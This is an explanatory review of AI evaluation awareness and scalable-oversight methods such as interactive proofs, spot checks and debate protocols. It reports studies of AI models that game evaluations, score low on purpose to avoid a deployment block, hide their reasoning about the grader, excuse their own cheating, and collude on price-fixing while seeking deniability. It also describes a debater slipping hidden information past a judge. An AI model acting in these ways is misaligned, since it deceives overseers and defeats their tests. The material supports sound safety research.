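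More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognize. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5.2 suspected a test about as often as in real use, and Ivanov reports having made scheming tests indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov adds that it would do little harm if models always expected evaluations, as long as they couldn't tell which situations really were evaluations. The bound on behavior gaps likewise depends on how different tests and real use look to a model, not on its general level of suspicion.

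Testers can hide which behavior counts, but this can make a test less accurate. In the warnings study, the purpose stayed hidden in the runs where the model guessed the opposite purpose, and those runs had the lowest success rate. Unlike a prover who can't see the verifier's coin, a model that doesn't know a test's purpose has many clues to guess from, and may act consistently on a wrong guess. The result then depends on that guess as well as on the model's inclinations. Telling the model the purpose doesn't solve the problem, because it may then respect warnings only because it is being tested.

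The particular test case is the easiest thing to hide, because the tester can draw it after the model finishes its work. In peralice's programming task, tuning the program to the evaluation data would have gained little if the tester had measured the finished program on fresh data. Testers still need to protect what they hide, because agents have sometimes tried to get hidden answers, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes.

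A new case may also resemble old ones so closely that the model recognizes the kind of test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots very similar to ones used in its training. Over the later stages of training, the share of honeypots in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%. Drawing new examples from that collection would have kept the exact scenario secret but not its purpose.

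### Concealment or misreading

A model that behaves differently in tests may be hiding how it would otherwise behave in order to pass, or it may be sincerely trying to do the right thing and misreading an artificial scenario. Clearer and more realistic tests should correct a misreading, but a model that hides its inclinations would do so again whenever it noticed a test.

The warnings study is evidence against successful concealment, because concealment would have made the models behave better in tests than in real use. But it doesn't show that the models were sincere. A model optimizing only for its grade would also fail if it guessed wrong about what the tester was counting.

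Other tests show the pattern that concealment predicts. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and adding awareness reduced it. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* placed honeypots in four codebases in real use and gave models goals that conflicted with their task. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. Recognizing the test usually suppressed the scheming, though some models schemed anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, these results show how awareness affects a model that has a conflicting goal, but not how many models acquire one in ordinary training.

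One explanation for both patterns is that the model does whatever it thinks the grader wants. Such a model will do well when the purpose of a test is obvious and badly when the purpose is easy to mistake. A model can easily tell what the right behavior is once it recognizes a test for covert sabotage, but the right behavior is less clear when the test involves a note in a folder.

Some cases fit neither reading well. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 took part in a simulated business. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then fixed prices anyway and called it "market stabilization". It correctly recognized that it was in a simulation, where no real customers could be harmed, and it didn't behave better because of the test. But it also looked for "plausible deniability", which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that nothing in a simulation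 matters.

Testers could separate the two readings by changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | A model that behaves well only to pass | A model that misreads the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signs of a test | Behaves worse | Behaves better |
| Give a clear instruction, but lead the model to believe that the grader rewards the opposite | Follows the grader | Follows the instruction |
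| Keep the questions the same, but make a high score prevent the model's deployment | May score lower on purpose | Scores the same |

The results for the first change are mixed, as the warnings study and Hobbhahn's report show. For the second, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives models opposite beliefs about what earns a reward and checks whether their behavior follows. The paper mentions a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right end of the level, so the agent learned to run right, not to look for coins. An observer couldn't tell the two habits apart until someone moved the coin. Changing what a model believes about its rewards serves the same purpose as moving the coin, as long as the training that instills the belief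 doesn't alter much else.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried something close to the third change. They told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block it. During reinforcement learning, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the version that gave the model a reason to score low. In that version, o3 showed misaligned behavior in 1.7% of runs at the end of that training and 10.8% by the time of its release. This is evidence that the model acted strategically in a minority of runs, although a sincere model might also have taken the threshold as a hint that the tester wanted a low score.

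A model's written reasoning may not show whether it is thinking about the grader. In another of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which gives the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs after reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of the text. Both hypotheses predict these results, and the researchers were still working on a way to tell them apart when they published.

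Asking a model about its behavior afterward has also been unreliable. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI safety institute found that models described their own cheating on cybersecurity tests as wrong in fewer than half of cases. They often admitted what they had done but presented it as allowed. Both a model that had misunderstood the rules and one that was making excuses would say this.

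## Questioning an AI about a claim it defends

A model's account of its own behavior is hard to check against anything else. A claim about a timetable or a calculation is easier to check because a person can compare parts of the model's argument with independent records, though they may not have time to check all of it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, gives rules for such a review, with the model as the prover and the person as the verifier.

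In one example, a model writes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organizer turns this claim into a list of requirements, such as that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or she runs out of time, and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

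Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. A random check misses the conflict with probability 19/20, or 0.95. If a check hits the conflict, no answer from the model can pass it, because the recorded times overlap. The chance that 58 random checks all miss the conflict is 5.1%, and a 59th check lowers it to 4.8%.

### The evidence threshold

The organizer can keep a running score instead of fixing the number of checks in advance. The score starts at 1, and after each passed check she divides it by $q$, the highest probability that the check would pass if the claim were false. With $q = 0.95$, each pass raises the score by about 5%. She accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the false acceptance rate she will tolerate. For $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is 20, and the score crosses it on the 59th pass.

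The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with \$1 and stakes all of it on every check passing. A pass multiplies her money by $1/q$, and a failure takes everything. If the claim is false and she has $M$ dollars before a check, the average amount she has after it is

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) \cdot \frac{M}{q} \le M.$$

So whenever she stops, she has at most \$1 on average. Suppose she stops if she reaches \$20, which happens with probability $p$. Her average is then at least $20p$ dollars, so $p$ can't exceed 5%.

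This argument doesn't depend on which question comes next or how many follow. The value of $q$ can change from round to round, as long as the organizer sets it before each check and it is correct given everything said so far. A fixed list and fresh random draws guarantee this, since the model can't influence either.

The chance that a follow-up question about a suspicious entry will expose an error is unknown, but the organizer can still ask such questions if she mixes them with random ones. Suppose she tosses a coin in each round to choose between a random requirement and a question of her own. Each round then exposes a conflict with probability at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{20}$, so $q$ is 0.975 and she needs 119 passes instead of 59.

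### The cost to true claims

Each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may cite the wrong record or the organizer may misread a time. If a true claim passes each round 99% of the time, it passes all 59 with probability $0.99^{59}$, or about 55%. To pass all 59 rounds 95% of the time, it would have to pass each round about 99.91% of the time.

In this small example, the organizer would do better to check all 20 requirements once. This exposes any conflict as long as she reads the records correctly, and a true claim passes 82% of the time. Random checks save work only when a false claim violates many requirements. If a mistake violated five of the 20, eleven random checks would be enough. Zhang and colleagues give a harder example with 100 requirements and an organizer who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. She would need 332 passed checks,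 but her budget is 20 rounds.

### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues have tested the protocol in simulations but not yet on people. In the simulations, one language model answered a question and argued for its answer, and a second model could challenge the weakest part of the argument before accepting or rejecting it. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection.

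In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the second model accepted it and the first model never changed it. By Bayes' rule, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong answers. That ratio is in the last column.

| Questions | Model that answered | Model that checked | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio of the rates |
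|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 2.0 |

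On GPQA Diamond, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was good evidence that an answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave too few wrong answers for a reliable figure. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though this could be chance. Perhaps Haiku lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

The researchers also ran two stress tests on GPQA Diamond, giving Sonnet the right answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. In the first test, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. In the second, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers, but the difference could again be due to chance. Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's sincere mistakes (7 of 47), probably because both models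 found those questions hard. A soundness guarantee also has to cover the most effective way of lying, and testing two ways reveals little about that.

The second model didn't draw random requirements from a list or use an evidence threshold, so the simulations don't test the guarantees. They also can't show how often people would misread a record, or how well people would concentrate by the fortieth check. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The results were discouraging because judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

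### Spreading an error over the whole proof

A tester needs far fewer checks if a single error makes many of them fail. In Freivalds' check, one wrong entry in a matrix product causes a failure for at least half of all random columns. For a product with 20 rows and 20 columns, a wrong answer passes five such checks at most 3.1% of the time. Comparing randomly chosen entries would take about 1,200 checks to reduce the chance of missing a single wrong entry to 5%.

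Polynomials can do something similar for the schedule. Each of the 20 requirements gets the value 0 if the schedule satisfies it and 1 if it doesn't. In arithmetic modulo 101, exactly one polynomial of degree 19 or less takes these values at the points 1 to 20. If all the values are 0, the polynomial is 0 everywhere. If any value is 1, the polynomial is 0 at no more than 19 of the 101 possible points, because a nonzero polynomial of degree 19 or less has at most 19 roots. A random point therefore exposes the violation with probability at least 82/101, and two random points both miss it at most about 3.5% of the time.

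Someone has to compute the polynomial, and a dishonest model could supply a table of zeros instead. A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) avoids this by encoding the proof rather than a list of verdicts on its parts. At random points, the verifier tests whether the table is close to a polynomial, much as the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test does for linear functions, and checks equations that combine all the rules the proof has to follow. By the PCP theorem, the verifier needs to read only a fixed number of symbols per round for any claim in NP. Whatever table the model supplies, the verifier accepts a false claim at most half the time in each round, as in Freivalds' check.

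Ordinary arguments lack this property. A fifty-page argument can contain only one unjustified step, so a reader who samples a few pages will probably miss it. Encoding the argument would require expressing every step as an exact rule. That is possible for comparing session times, but not for a step such as "this clause is fair to the tenant", which depends on human judgment.

### Claims that depend on human judgment

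Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations that include questions to an outside source, such as a person or a database, whose inner workings the verifier can't see. A 2025 result shows that no efficient proof system with a single prover can cover all such computations. A computation's output may depend on every answer the source gives, and then the verifier has to check them all.

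Chen and colleagues therefore look at robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong. In one version of their method, the model commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a hash, then proves cryptographically that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks random entries from the list and asks the source those questions again. If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be wrong. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, about 59 spot checks keep the chance of accepting a false result below 5%, however long the list is.

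One suggestion is that many tasks can be made robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional human mistakes, but not against one bad clause in a contract. If a contract has 1,000 clauses and five people judge each one, a model can hide a bad clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers. Random spot checks would then need about 5,000 draws to catch this.

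### Letting an opponent find the flaw

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, replaces the random draw with an opponent that has an incentive to look for the flaw. Two AI models defend opposing answers before a human judge, and training rewards each for winning. In the schedule example, the second model would point to the violated requirement, and the judge would need one check instead of 59.

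*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, and the change's author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The dispute narrows to which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

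Debate can save the judge a great deal of reading. In one form of cross-examination, Alice writes down every step of a computation, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation with about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. The judge needs no random choices, because Bob searches for the error.

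This theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can reach. But Chen and colleagues point out that only the result for debate still holds when the computation includes human judgments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge. Debate also has weaknesses that more computing power doesn't remove. Chen and colleagues object that it assumes two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth.

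### Flaws that nobody can locate

The main objection to debate is that an honest debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime, although it is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that there is a factor, but he would have to factor the number to know which range contains it. If he guesses, he is right one time in ten. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones and Bob guesses again, hundreds of times. He almost certainly ends up at a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins. Here, Bob could show the judge the result of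 the Miller–Rabin test instead, but other arguments may have no such shortcut.

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives Bob an easier task. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to find a part where his estimate is too high or too low. If one part in ten is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90% chance. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of these errors, so it is very small.

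The guarantee allows Bob computing power that grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each step. That factor is about a billion for ten parts, so the result is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Three other researchers found and fixed an error in the original proof and are now co-authors of the corrected version, dated July 2026.

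Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved a guarantee that holds for each individual question. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and puts the share at two thirds. If the true share is at most half, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. Eleven picks raise this to about 96%.

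If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report can reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he can show that her argument is this fragile, and she loses the debate.

An argument may also have several levels, in which each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims. With three levels and a one-in-four chance at each, Bob exposes a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so 191 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing one. The complete argument has 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better.

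Both protocols deal with obfuscation by excluding fragile arguments, including honest ones. Alice's argument about the prime number fails because it needs all ten ranges to be free of factors, and an honest mathematician's proof would fail too if it needed every one of its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. Li and colleagues add that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgments. This suspicion is reasonable for a literature review but less so for a contract or a program, where a single bad clause or line may be the whole problem.

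### Experiments with judges

Experiments have mostly used simpler debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, and helped less or not at all when the judge could see everything.

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A strong model solved programming or visual logic problems and argued for its solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. In the debates, a critic also said whether it agreed with each solution and why. The score in the table measures how well the judge recognized both right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

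| Debater and judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
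| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

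Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In these experiments, debate worked more like a second opinion than the step-by-step narrowing the theorems rely on. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised model became stronger.

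Developers also have to train models to debate well, and a theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising more capable systems should center on learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Li and colleagues mention what may be the closest example, a large-scale training method for mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

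### True claims and hidden aims

All of these methods limit how often a questioner accepts a false statement. They don't show how the model defending the statement will act. A model can use accurate records to defend a true claim about a schedule and still delete someone's files the next day.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that this gap exists even within a debate. In the protocol it analyzes, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge tolerates small errors. A debater with a hidden purpose can shift each report slightly up or down without hurting its chances of winning. The shifts can carry information unrelated to the question, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues add a check for persistent deviations, which limits this method but doesn't rule out other ways of passing information.

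A claim can also be about the model's own behavior. Suppose a developer commits to a model's weights, removes all randomness from its replies, and claims that no input of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model produce text that a certain filter flags. This is a precise mathematical statement, much like the claim that a formula has no solutions, so the developer could in principle prove it with the sum-check protocol. But every known general method requires the prover to do about as much work as trying every possible input.

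Random checks can't replace such a proof, because they are very unlikely to find a single hidden trigger among an astronomical number of possible inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their guarantees may not be available for claims about how a program behaves on every input. Even if the developer proved the claim, the proof would cover only the harms that the filter recognizes.
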